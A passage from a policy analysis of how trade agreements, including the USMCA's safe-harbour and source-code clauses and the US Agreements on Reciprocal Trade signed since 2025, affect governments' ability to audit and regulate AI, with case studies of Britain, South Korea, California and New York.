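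In 2018 the United States, Mexico and Canada agreed to replace their 1994 trade agreement with the USMCA. Under Article 19.17, as given in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, a government may not treat a platform "as an information content provider in determining liability for harms" unless the platform helped to create the content. It also may not penalise a platform for good-faith moderation. Goldman (2018), in the blog post *Good News!*, believed the USMCA was the first trade agreement or treaty to include such a rule.

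The article does not apply to intellectual property, and governments can still enforce criminal law and take measures necessary to protect public morals. Under an annex, a 2018 American law against online sex trafficking counts as one of these measures. Congress had just narrowed Section 230 with that law, so the United States made sure the treaty would allow it. Mexico got three extra years to comply.

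A footnote to the article lets governments comply through court decisions instead of a new statute. Goldman expected Canada to rely on the footnote and thought its case was weak, because Canadian courts can hold a site liable for defamation that it knew about. *CDA 230 Goes North American* (Krishnamurthy, Lenner and colleagues, 2020) concluded that Canadian law was incompatible with the article and recommended legislation. A legal analysis on JD Supra suggests that Canadian immunity need not become as broad as American immunity.

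Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found a gap in Article 19.17 of the USMCA. The article limits liability, meaning a finding of fault, but a court can order a platform to act without finding it at fault. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, although Google had done nothing wrong. A Californian court refused to enforce the order because of Section 230, but the USMCA wording would probably allow an order like it.

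Supporters wanted the rule to spread further. In *USMCA Interactive Computer Service Provisions Put America's Digital Economy First*, the technology industry group NetChoice predicted that Canada and Mexico would benefit from copying American protections. Goldman argued that a clear statutory shield ends weak lawsuits quickly and cheaply, which matters most to new companies, and that it protects lawful speech that platforms would otherwise delete for fear of being sued.

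### Duties that governments imposed anyway

Some politicians feared that these clauses would lock in light regulation. The Logic's *USMCA could limit Canada's ability to regulate online platforms* reports warnings from Canadian opposition MPs and from the British MP Damian Collins, who wanted no such clause in a trade deal between Britain and the United States. Later events gave these warnings limited support, because countries bound by the clauses still imposed new duties on online companies.

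Canada passed its Online Streaming Act in 2023. Its broadcasting regulator then required streaming services with at least C$25 million in annual revenue to pay 5% of revenue into funds for Canadian content and local news. Canada relies on the USMCA's exception for cultural industries, which also allows the United States to retaliate. CCIA (2026), a trade association for large American technology companies, argued in a submission to USTR that the Canadian rules would violate several parts of the agreement if not for the exception.

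Australia accepted the copyright safe harbour in its 2004 trade agreement with the United States. In 2021 it passed a code that lets the government make platforms bargain with news publishers over payment. In November 2025 it passed a law that makes streaming services with over a million Australian subscribers spend 10% of their programme budget, or 7.5% of their Australian revenue, on new local productions. CCIA argues that the streaming law breaches other articles of the 2004 agreement and wants USTR to seek its repeal. The safe harbour covers only copyright infringement by users, so it does not block these laws or Australia's enforceable codes on online harm.

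No trade agreement with the United States obliged the European Union to keep the safe harbour it adopted in 2000. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing sites liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made their best efforts to prevent them. CCIA calls this a departure from global norms. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept conditional protection from liability for other illegal content but added duties, such as risk assessments for the largest platforms, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches.

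A safe harbour clause blocks only laws that make a platform liable for what someone else wrote. Governments can still require platforms to contribute money, report on their work or assess risks. Such a clause would probably do little for an AI developer, because it does not protect a company that helps to create the content, and a chatbot writes its own answers.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Ministers who drop a proposal because of a treaty leave few traces, so the laws that passed are an incomplete sample. American enforcement was also mild for most of the period, consisting mainly of watch lists. Since 2025, the United States has tied tariffs directly to other countries' digital rules. The clauses also constrain the United States, which exported them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that Article 19.17 complicates any attempt in Congress to repeal Section 230 outright.

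### The wording of source-code clauses

A source-code clause protects a company from having to reveal how its software works. Negotiators introduced these clauses because some governments made foreign companies hand over their technology in return for permission to do business. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions.

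The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose text is about ten years old, has one of the most restrictive source-code clauses. It lets governments require a company to modify code to comply with the law, but it has no exception that lets a regulator see the code.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA is the usual American model for source-code rules. It bars member governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by someone from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still demand the code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if it safeguards the code against unauthorised disclosure.

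The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs), which the United States has been signing since October 2025 and can enforce with tariffs, have broader wording. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (CCIA, 2026) lists ten, all with a source-code clause. Under Article 3.4 of both the Malaysian and Cambodian agreements, the government may not require American companies to hand over "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Both keep the USMCA's exception for specific investigations and inspections. Malaysia also obtained exceptions for government purchasing, critical infrastructure, financial supervision, commercial contracts and changes needed to make software comply with the law. Cambodia's article has none of these additional exceptions.

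The United States withdrew its support for source-code clauses in October 2023, saying that they restricted its room to regulate AI, but put them into the ARTs two years later. New Zealand stopped negotiating such clauses after a tribunal on Māori rights found that the CPTPP version did not adequately address concerns about biased algorithms. Britain, the EU, Australia, Singapore and Japan have continued to sign agreements with these clauses, but with wider exceptions. For example, the agreement between Britain and Ukraine extends access to designated bodies that check whether products meet legal requirements, and makes clear that a written description of an algorithm is not source code.

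### What the clauses mean for an AI safety audit

The effect on AI depends on the difference between a program's code and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with one line of code:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × district

Here "district" is 1 for people from a poor district and 0 for everyone else. If training sets w₂ to 0, the district has no effect, but if training sets it to −5, applicants from the poor district lose five points. The source code is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the code cannot tell whether the bank discriminates. A large language model works the same way, with billions of weights or more.

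An auditor can find out what the model does by testing it or examining its weights. The code can help answer other questions, such as which behaviour the developer rewarded in training or whether a safety filter is switched on. Jones and colleagues stress that auditors can assess a system more thoroughly when they have access to its weights, internal calculations, training methods, data and internal test results.

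The table shows how the two wordings would apply to each request a government might make when auditing an American developer's model before letting the company sell it. No trade tribunal seems to have ruled on these questions, so the entries are interpretations.

| Auditor's request | USMCA, Article 19.16 | Malaysian and Cambodian ARTs |
|---|---|---|
| Send test prompts and read the answers | Allowed on most readings | Allowed on most readings |
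| Written safety reports and test results | Allowed | Company could object that they are "proprietary knowledge" |
| Logs of how people have used the model | Allowed | Same objection possible |
| Model weights | Unclear | Stronger objection, since weights are valuable secrets |
| Training code or safety-filter code, from every developer | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same code, in an investigation of one incident | Allowed | Allowed |

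Jones and colleagues complicate the first row by noting that few agreements define source code, so a company could argue that the term includes the interface through which outsiders send prompts. If a tribunal agreed, governments would struggle to require even the simplest tests. This argument seems weak, because an auditor can use an interface without seeing the code behind it, but a definition in the treaty would remove the doubt.

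A more serious problem is that the exception may not cover audits before release. Critics interpret "specific investigation" to mean that regulators must wait until something goes wrong. But the list also includes "inspection" and "examination", and neither word requires suspicion of wrongdoing. A regulator could argue that examining one named model before its release is a specific examination. A general rule requiring every developer to submit its code would be much harder to defend.

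The ban in the ARTs is also wider than its exception. The ban covers "other proprietary knowledge", but the exception mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. After an accident, a developer could argue that its model weights are proprietary knowledge, not code, so investigators have no right to them. Malaysia might reply that an investigator's order is not a condition of doing business.

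These clauses don't affect access that a developer gives voluntarily. Most also exclude government purchasing, so a ministry that buys an AI system can ask for the code in the contract. Private auditors are in a weaker position because the exceptions usually name only regulators and courts. Jones and colleagues recommend wording that covers any check done on a regulator's behalf.

### The case for the clauses

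CCIA argues that companies need protection because code they disclose can reach competitors. Its main example is China, where American cloud companies have had to hand over intellectual property, know-how and the operation of their services to Chinese partners. It sees the same danger in new demands for information about AI training data, and doubts that the summary of training content required by the EU AI Act is compatible with trade secrecy.

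For frontier AI, security is another argument against requiring developers to give regulators their model weights. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, and each regulator that holds a copy gives thieves another target. The argument is weaker against inspections, because auditors can examine the weights on the developer's own computers.

Jones and colleagues doubt that the clauses add much protection. The governments that force companies to give up technology have not agreed to them, and companies normally cannot invoke a trade agreement themselves, though they can already sue under copyright and trade secret law. CCIA could answer that the ARTs bring in more countries, and that a treaty may prevent a bad law, while a lawsuit could only respond to it later.

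### The EU AI Act and the agreement between India and the EU

The EU has signed trade agreements with source-code clauses while writing its own rules for AI audits. Jones and colleagues, citing a 2023 report by the news service Euractiv, say the EU narrowed the AI Act's rules on access to code to keep them consistent with its trade commitments. Under Article 74 of the final Act, authorities can see the code of a high-risk system only if they need it to check compliance and tests based on data and documents have proved insufficient. Companies also wanted to protect their trade secrets, so trade commitments may not be the only reason for these limits. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request access through interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

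India and the EU concluded a trade agreement in January 2026. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that it leaves India with less power over European AI than the EU has at home. Article 9.9 bans demands for source code, including the code inside products such as medical devices, with exceptions for investigations, inspections, court cases and remedies under competition law. India's agreement with Britain allows more access. It specifies that documents describing an algorithm are not protected as code, and it lists "algorithmic accountability" as a reason for access. Kushe thinks that without such wording Indian regulators will be able to examine source code only after harm has occurred.

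That conclusion may be too pessimistic. If inspections under Article 74 of the AI Act are compatible with the agreement, an Indian law with the same limits should be too. India has no such law, since its government chose voluntary guidelines. The complaint about the missing footnote on documents is more convincing, because European companies could contest requests that the British text protects. India could ask for the British wording when the agreement is reviewed after five years.

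### The 2026 review of the USMCA

The USMCA requires its members to review it after six years, so the first review was due in July 2026. According to a letter from Sen. Warren's office, USTR collects comments, holds hearings and uses the results to set its negotiating objectives. In November 2025, CCIA used this process to propose an annex on AI. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, writes in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that the annex would stop governments from requiring developers to disclose their models' inner workings, including the weights, before selling a product. The proposal suggests that the industry does not consider weights clearly protected under the present text.

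Rahimian Bajgiran warns that such proposals tend to become American policy. In March 2026 USTR's annual report on trade barriers criticised Canada's plans for a cloud under national control, in language close to CCIA's submission. The timing is consistent with industry influence, but USTR may have reached the same view independently, and the example concerns cloud computing, not model weights. Canada had no AI law in force to defend. Rahimian Bajgiran wants Canada to ask for scheduled audits of systems that affect workers and consumers, and compares Article 19.16 to a treaty that stopped health officials from inspecting drug factories. The comparison goes too far, because officials can still test a system's behaviour and read its documentation.

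On 22 July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They want any revised agreement to drop source-code secrecy, which they call "far broader than what is necessary" to prevent theft of intellectual property, and they object to the attempt to extend it to model weights. They asked Greer to answer three questions by 5 August: whether officials had discussed such terms with technology executives, whether anyone had promised such terms in exchange for donations, and whether the administration would rule out trade agreements that override federal, state or local AI rules.

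Their concern about American regulators needs a qualification, because Article 19.16 protects software that someone from another member country owns and so does not stop California from demanding code from a Californian developer. The article could matter if the owner were Canadian or Mexican, and state legislators seldom write rules that depend on a company's nationality. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, another group of House members makes a similar objection and adds that the clause conflicts with proposed laws on the right to repair equipment.

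Critics of the digital terms do not necessarily oppose the USMCA as a whole. In April 2026, 41 senators from both parties urged its renewal, according to MLex's *Bipartisan group of senators urges Trump administration on USMCA renewal* (2026). If all three governments confirm that they want to continue it, the agreement runs for another 16 years. Otherwise they must review it every year until it expires in 2036, which would give critics and industry a yearly chance to reopen the source-code clause.

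## US tariff deals and technology pacts since 2025

Source-code clauses are one part of a wider American effort to change other countries' digital rules. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump warned that the United States would investigate foreign taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American companies and respond with tariffs, as Kirkwood recounts in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). In April he imposed "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries, and governments that wanted lower rates had to bargain for them. If trade pressure explains why different countries have similar permissive AI rules, the deals that followed should contain demands about AI.

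### From binding agreements to export policy

The deals and pacts differ greatly in legal force. The strongest are the ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs), which CCIA calls binding trade commitments. Each takes effect only after both governments have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other, immediately in Cambodia's case and 90 days later in Indonesia's. It is unclear how many of the ten have taken effect.

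Preliminary deals with the EU, India, South Korea, Britain and others set terms for later negotiations. The Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea are memorandums that create no legal duties. The export policy in the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 needs no partner's signature. Under it, the US aims to sell allies the "full stack" of American AI, from chips and data centres to models, applications and technical standards. *US, UK tech deal reveals regulation, policy, safety ventures* (Hersey, 2025) connects the British memorandum to this plan.

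| Instrument | Partners | Legal force | Wording on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements on Reciprocal Trade | Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia, Taiwan | Binding once in force | No known clause on AI law |
| Preliminary deals | EU, India, Japan, South Korea, UK and others | Mostly political | Investment in AI and chips (Japan, South Korea) |
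| Technology Prosperity Deals | UK, Japan, South Korea | None | "Pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" |
| AI export policy | None needed | US policy only | Exports of the "full stack" |

The instruments that mention AI policy are unenforceable. The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs) can still affect AI laws because their general clauses on digital services also cover AI products.

### How an AI law could count as discrimination

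All ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade contain a digital non-discrimination clause. In the *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, signed on 26 October 2025, Malaysia promises not to take measures that discriminate against American digital services or digitally delivered American products. The other clauses are nearly the same, although Bangladesh's covers only digital products.

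A Malaysian law that required safety tests only for American chatbots would clearly break this promise. A law with a size threshold is harder to judge. If Malaysia adopted the threshold in South Korea's law and required tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the rule would not mention nationality, but it would apply mostly to American developers, perhaps to some Chinese ones, and to no Malaysian company.

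The United States could argue that the rule discriminates in practice, and Malaysia could respond by citing the agreement's wording. Article 3.1, on digital taxes, bars discrimination "in law or in fact", but Article 3.2, on digital services, omits those words, so it may cover only open discrimination. Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, points out that the deals do not define discrimination and that duties with thresholds might count as discriminatory.

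Malaysia also obtained a footnote to the clause, which says that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest". *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* suggests that the footnote may have little value. None of the eight comparable agreements whose texts were public when the post appeared has this footnote. It begins "for greater certainty", a phrase that treaty drafters use to spell out what a text already means, so it supports Malaysia's reading of the clause but does not create an exception. It might help most in a dispute over a threshold, because Malaysia could point to a public purpose, such as preventing accidents with the most capable models.

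Some other clauses could restrict AI laws more than the digital clause does. Eight of the ten ARTs have a general services clause, and most of these forbid governments from treating American suppliers worse than domestic or other foreign ones. Ecuador's goes further and prohibits new barriers that "restrict U.S. services suppliers", regardless of how Ecuador treats other suppliers. The United States could therefore object if Ecuador required every AI developer, domestic or foreign, to hold a licence.

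Malaysia's agreement also affects AI inside physical products. Malaysia must admit American goods without further conformity checks if they meet applicable American or international standards. If Malaysia copied the EU's checks on high-risk products into its own law, it might therefore be unable to apply them to an American medical device that contains AI. This requirement applies to goods, so it should not affect online chatbots.

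### Consultation duties and enforcement

Several ARTs also limit the digital agreements that a partner may sign with other countries. The table is based on *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions*, which does not cover Jordan's agreement.

| If the partner plans or signs a digital trade deal with another country | Partners |
|---|---|
| It must first consult the United States if the deal endangers "essential U.S. interests" | Malaysia, Cambodia |
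| It must first "communicate" with the United States in the same case | Indonesia |
| The United States may end the ART and restore the reciprocal tariff | Guatemala, Taiwan, Bangladesh (if consultations fail) |
| No such clause | Argentina, El Salvador, Ecuador |

Taiwan's clause refers to a list of countries in American law that includes China and Russia, while Guatemala's refers only to "certain countries". Malaysia's does not specify who decides whether a deal endangers American interests.

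Malaysia's agreement requires it to consult the United States about digital deals that endanger US interests. Another article lets the United States end the agreement and restore tariffs if Malaysia signs a free trade or "preferential economic agreement" that endangers those interests. A digital deal that includes tariff cuts or special access for companies could fall under both articles. Guatemala's agreement has a similar clause on free trade deals with non-market economies, according to Supply Chain Dive.

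These clauses matter for AI because digital trade agreements increasingly include AI chapters, where governments agree on common principles or on whose test results to accept. Malaysia would have to consult the US before signing such an agreement if the US considered it harmful. A treaty that covered only AI safety would probably not count as a trade agreement.

Enforcement depends on the complaining party's judgement. Under Article 7.4 of the US-Malaysia agreement, a government that thinks the other has broken it should seek consultations "when practicable", and may then act under its own law. The main text sets up no arbitration panel, so the US Trade Representative, who may have brought the complaint, would hear Malaysia's argument about the missing words in Article 3.2.

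Most ARTs also explicitly leave either side free to impose extra tariffs against unfair trade practices or import surges, or to protect its security, so a partner that keeps every promise can still face a new tariff. Either side can withdraw from Malaysia's agreement with 180 days' notice. Malaysia could escape the clause on digital services this way, but it would give up its lower tariff rate.

### What the deals say about AI policy

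Giardini studied the deals available by December 2025 and found wording on AI mainly in the Technology Prosperity Deals and two investment deals. CCIA's guide to the ten ARTs, last updated in August 2026, has sections on data flows, source code and digital taxes but none on AI rules.

The US and British governments agree in their memorandum to work on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*. Lawyers at the firm thought the deal could shape how British regulation develops. The US-Japan *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, signed in Tokyo on 28 October 2025 and published by Japan's Cabinet Office, uses the same phrase and adds that the frameworks should support a technology ecosystem led by the two countries. The text says it creates no binding rights or obligations and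 commits nobody to spend money, so neither government has to pass, repeal or delay any law.

The phrase "pro-innovation" in the memorandums is weak evidence that Washington imposed its preferences. Britain used it in the title of its AI white paper in March 2023, more than two years before its memorandum. Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, five months before it signed its own. Both governments were promising to continue a policy they already had. The memorandums may still make that policy more awkward to abandon, since a minister who proposes binding rules will have to explain why they count as pro-innovation.

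The Japanese text is more specific about safety testing, and proposes "refocusing" the partnership between Japan's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on a shared mission to promote AI innovation through a secure and trustworthy ecosystem. The two bodies would work on measurement methods, industry standards and understanding advanced models. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* describes the same change for South Korea's institute. The same test method can support a safety law or a marketing claim, so the change may affect the focus of the institutes' research more than whether that research continues.

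### Washington's reasons and the objections

US officials present the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs) as ordinary market-opening deals. When El Salvador signed in January 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the agreement would "lower trade barriers facing American workers and producers", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Signs the U.S.–El Salvador Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Latin American deals also lists national security and supply chains among their aims. The stated aims of the technology deals include AI exports and bringing regulatory approaches closer together.

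American officials use harsher language about European digital rules. Giardini reports that they have attacked a "European model of fear and overregulation" and called the EU's fines on Apple and Meta "economic extortion". The underlying legal complaint is that thresholds single out American companies. Britain's digital services tax, for example, takes 2% of revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, but only from companies with more than £500 million in such revenue worldwide and £25 million from British users. Trump's first administration argued that the tax discriminated against companies such as Google and Amazon. CCIA, whose members include the largest platforms, says that rules aimed at leading platforms often lack clear evidence of harm to consumers and can serve as industrial policy.

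Regulators have reasons unrelated to nationality for setting thresholds: large platforms and very capable models can do more damage, and small companies find it harder to pay for compliance. A fair test would be whether the rule would bind a domestic company that grew to the same size. Malaysia's hypothetical AI law and Britain's tax would both pass. The United States could reply that this makes no practical difference while no domestic company is near the threshold.

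Critics also object to how the deals work. Kirkwood asks whether Britain will trade away its power to regulate digital companies for a deal with uncertain benefits. Giardini argues that the duties to consult give Washington influence over future agreements and make it harder for Malaysia and Cambodia to hedge between larger powers. The post comparing the ARTs describes these duties as an attempt to block international rules that Washington dislikes, mainly because of their connections to China. Many American allies share the security aim of keeping China from writing digital standards, but Malaysia's clause applies to deals with any country.

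### Counting digital rules before and after

Giardini used the Digital Policy Alert database, which records new laws, bills, guidance and enforcement cases, to measure whether governments had changed their behaviour at home. He compared the eight months before Trump's memorandum of February 2025 with the eight months after it. Total entries fell from 2,428 to 2,328. Entries on restrictions of cross-border data flows fell by roughly a quarter, with binding measures falling more than guidance, and entries on direct taxes fell by more than half. Giardini describes an emerging chilling effect but says he does not infer causality from the data.

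The total fell by only 100 entries, or about 4%. If the entries were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. But one bill can lead to several entries, so chance could produce such a gap even more often. Researchers also add some entries late, which would understate activity in the second period.

The fall in data-flow restrictions is larger, but whether it could be chance depends on the number of cases. A fall from 40 to 30 could easily be chance, while a fall from 400 to 300 almost certainly would not be. Even a fall too large to be chance would not show that American pressure caused it, because governments might have passed fewer such rules anyway. A stronger study would compare countries that were negotiating with Washington to countries that were not, as economists compared European and American venture funding after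 the GDPR.

The figures also come too early to measure the effect of the ARTs, because the second period ended in late October 2025, around the time that Malaysia and Cambodia signed the first two. They show only what governments did under tariff threats, before any agreement bound them. They do not show how much of any change concerned AI rules, and Giardini thinks the effect on AI policy has been limited so far.

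Individual decisions are better evidence of cause. Canada rescinded its 3% digital services tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going. Switzerland was late to publish a draft law on online platforms, and one explanation given during the tariff talks was that "more important things come first". Brazil reportedly delayed a digital tax bill for the same reason, but introduced it in July 2025. The Canadian case has the demand, channel and response that Simmons and colleagues require as evidence of coercion, but none of the three cases concerns AI.

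### After the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by the toy company Learning Resources, that the emergency law used to impose the reciprocal tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling provides a test of whether trade pressure led governments to accept digital terms. Governments that accepted them only to escape these tariffs would be expected to try to withdraw once the tariffs were gone.

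Few did so openly. Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026), published two weeks after the ruling, lists eight signed ARTs. Ecuador was still at the framework stage and Jordan was not listed, but both had signed by August. The EU took longer over its deal of July 2025, which sets American tariffs of 15% on most EU exports and removes EU tariffs on American industrial goods. It had still not carried out its side after Trump's threats over Greenland. Member states gave final approval on 25 June 2026, nine days before Trump's deadline, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). Law360's *EU Implements US Trade Deal, With Safeguards* reports that the EU had modified the deal and added safeguards.

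Partners may have stayed because the tariff threat outlived the ruling. Washington replaced the old tariffs in several ways.

- Trump first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs for up to 150 days. In May the US Court of International Trade found these tariffs unlawful but barred their collection from only three importers, and the government appealed, according to the customs news in Walczyk (2026), *USTR Ambassador Greer Signs U.S. – El Salvador & Guatemala Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.
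- In June he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax on American companies, as Ingham reports in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (2026).
- In July he put a new 10% tariff on British goods just before the earlier levies expired (Lester, *Trump slaps new 10% tariff on UK goods*, 2026). He also used an untested legal justification for 50% tariffs on many Canadian goods, according to The Daily Star's *Trump tariff wall set to stay after Supreme Court blow* (2026).
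- In November USTR found that manufacturing practices in 14 economies justified action under Section 301, the part of the 1974 Act that covers unfair foreign practices. It proposed 15% on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026).

Paul Jones explains in *US proposes Section 301 tariffs on China, EU and dozens of countries* (2026) that the November proposals concern excess industrial capacity, not digital rules. But a government facing them has a reason to avoid a second dispute, this one over its AI law. The US can also use Section 301 directly against digital policies. Its investigation of Brazil, open in 2025, covered the country's rules on online content, among other subjects.

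The ruling weakened one sanction in the agreements with Guatemala, Bangladesh and Malaysia, which let the United States restore the tariff rate in the executive order of April 2025. That rate no longer has a legal basis, but Washington can still end the agreements or use another tariff law. Because the threat remained, it is impossible to tell from the ruling which partners would have kept their digital commitments without that threat.

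### Britain

Britain is a test case for trade pressure on three policies: an AI law the government had promised, a technology memorandum, and a tax on mostly American companies. The Labour government did not introduce the AI bill in its first year, and Giardini notes reports that it delayed the law to align with the United States. In September 2025 it signed the memorandum with the "pro-innovation" wording, and American companies made their investment pledges.

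The memorandum's text said it would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the wider trade framework of May 2025. The United States paused the memorandum in December 2025. ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* connects the dispute to the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from harmful content, and to the digital services tax, which raises about £800 million a year. Kirkwood also points to British rules that restrict American farm products. A British official told the *Financial Times* that the Americans wanted concessions outside the technology partnership, according to National Technology's *US pauses UK tech prosperity deal over wider trade disputes*. Talks on the memorandum had resumed by February 2026, but by October the two sides had not settled their differences over the tax and online safety.

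That summer, after Trump threatened a 100% tariff, British business groups warned that the dispute could cost manufacturers billions, as Koopman reports in *UK firms 'bracing for change' as Trump revives tariff threat* (2026). Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, had signalled stronger enforcement against technology companies, but days before he took office British diplomats assured Trump's officials that he would not target American firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

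In August Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the digital services tax, after the Trump administration warned that its tariff threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). Politico reported that Britain would replace the tax only once a global solution was in place. In September campaigners asked Burnham to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). The tax was still in place in late October, but the threat did influence British ministers. Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, had nearly cut the tax in return for lower tariffs.

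The AI bill has not appeared either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models only with developers' voluntary cooperation. But in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). On 30 November Burnham said humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But he put agreement among the G20 countries before a dedicated AI bill, which has no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

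A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more direct reason. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

Reynolds was concerned about access to technology, which tariffs do not affect. Pressure could come from companies, which might delay their models in Britain as Meta and Apple have done in the EU. It could also come from the US government, which could withhold models as it did in June 2026, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two of them from public access. Ministers may hold back a law for fear of either outcome, even if nobody has threatened them.

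Washington objected most strongly to Britain's digital services tax and openly threatened tariffs over it, but British ministers kept the tax. The AI law stalled, although there was no published American demand to drop it. American pressure may still have contributed, because a bill that does not yet exist is easier to give up than a tax that brings in £800 million a year. But the government also wanted American investment and hoped that AI would bring economic growth, and either aim could have caused the delay.

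### South Korea

South Korea faced similar demands and went ahead with its AI law. In their Strategic Trade and Investment Deal, South Korea and the United States commit to ensuring that American companies face neither discrimination nor "unnecessary barriers" in digital policy, including platform regulation and network usage fees, which would make services with heavy traffic pay internet providers. South Korea also promised to make it easier to transfer location, reinsurance and personal data abroad. CCIA considers the wording on digital services a political commitment, not an enforceable one.

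The phrase "unnecessary barriers" is broader than the digital clause in the ARTs, because a rule can be unnecessary even if it treats every company alike. In the separate technology memorandum, the White House expects to work with South Korea to reduce burdens on technology companies and app platforms, especially rules on where and how they host data. USTR has reportedly signalled that it would open trade investigations if Seoul pursued new digital regulations. A bill in the US Congress would authorise trade restrictions in response to Korean rules on digital competition.

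The AI Basic Act still took effect on schedule, less than three months after South Korea signed the memorandum. Trump's tariffs cannot have caused the Act's low maximum fine, because the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, before he returned to office. The science ministry's promise not to impose fines for at least the first year is more plausibly a concession, but the grace period also helps Korean companies, which must meet most of the same duties.

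Washington could most easily attack the Act's requirement that large foreign providers appoint a local representative, since Korean companies have no such duty. The Korean government could defend it as a practical need, because officials cannot easily serve an order on a company with no office in the country. American negotiators have concentrated on other Korean policies that American companies had long complained about, mainly platform rules, network fees and map data. The Act may have survived partly because it required little of American companies.

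## When light AI rules turn into binding ones

Australia, California and New York all moved towards binding AI rules in 2025 and 2026, even though American tariff threats gave governments a reason to keep technology rules light. If voluntary or light rules usually harden into binding ones, the present similarity between countries may soon fade. If they seldom do, they could last as long as the safe harbours for online platforms. The EU waited 19 years before it made large sharing sites liable for their users' copyright infringements.

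### How rules harden and what holds them in place

A light rule can become binding by four routes.

- An incident gives politicians a reason to act and makes opposition embarrassing. New bills should follow soon after it.
- Regulators gain experience. Officials run a voluntary scheme, learn which companies ignore it, and ask for legal powers. British ministers planned for this in 2023, when they chose to see whether regulators would apply the AI principles voluntarily before making it a duty.
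- Companies that face several different laws ask for a single one, even a binding one.
- Courts treat a company's public promises as duties, usually under consumer law.

Demand for a single rule depends on how much the existing laws differ. Suppose that following one state's AI law costs a developer $2 million a year, while a federal law that replaced all state laws would cost $5 million. With one state law, the developer opposes the federal one. With three different state laws, it pays $6 million and would rather have the federal law. But if the second and third states copy the first, the developer can reuse its paperwork, its costs stay near $2 million, and it no longer wants the federal law.

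Lobbying makes light AI rules less likely to become binding. So do exemptions, because the companies that benefit from an exemption will defend it. A government can also stop lower levels of government from passing stricter rules, even though legislators often try such rules there first.

### California and New York

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, state legislators turned from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it less than nine months later, according to the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53*. The law was not prompted by an accident, and it has applied since January 2026.

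Large AI companies had already published voluntary frameworks for preventing catastrophes. California's SB 53 requires them to publish such a framework and follow it, which makes their own commitments legally binding. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

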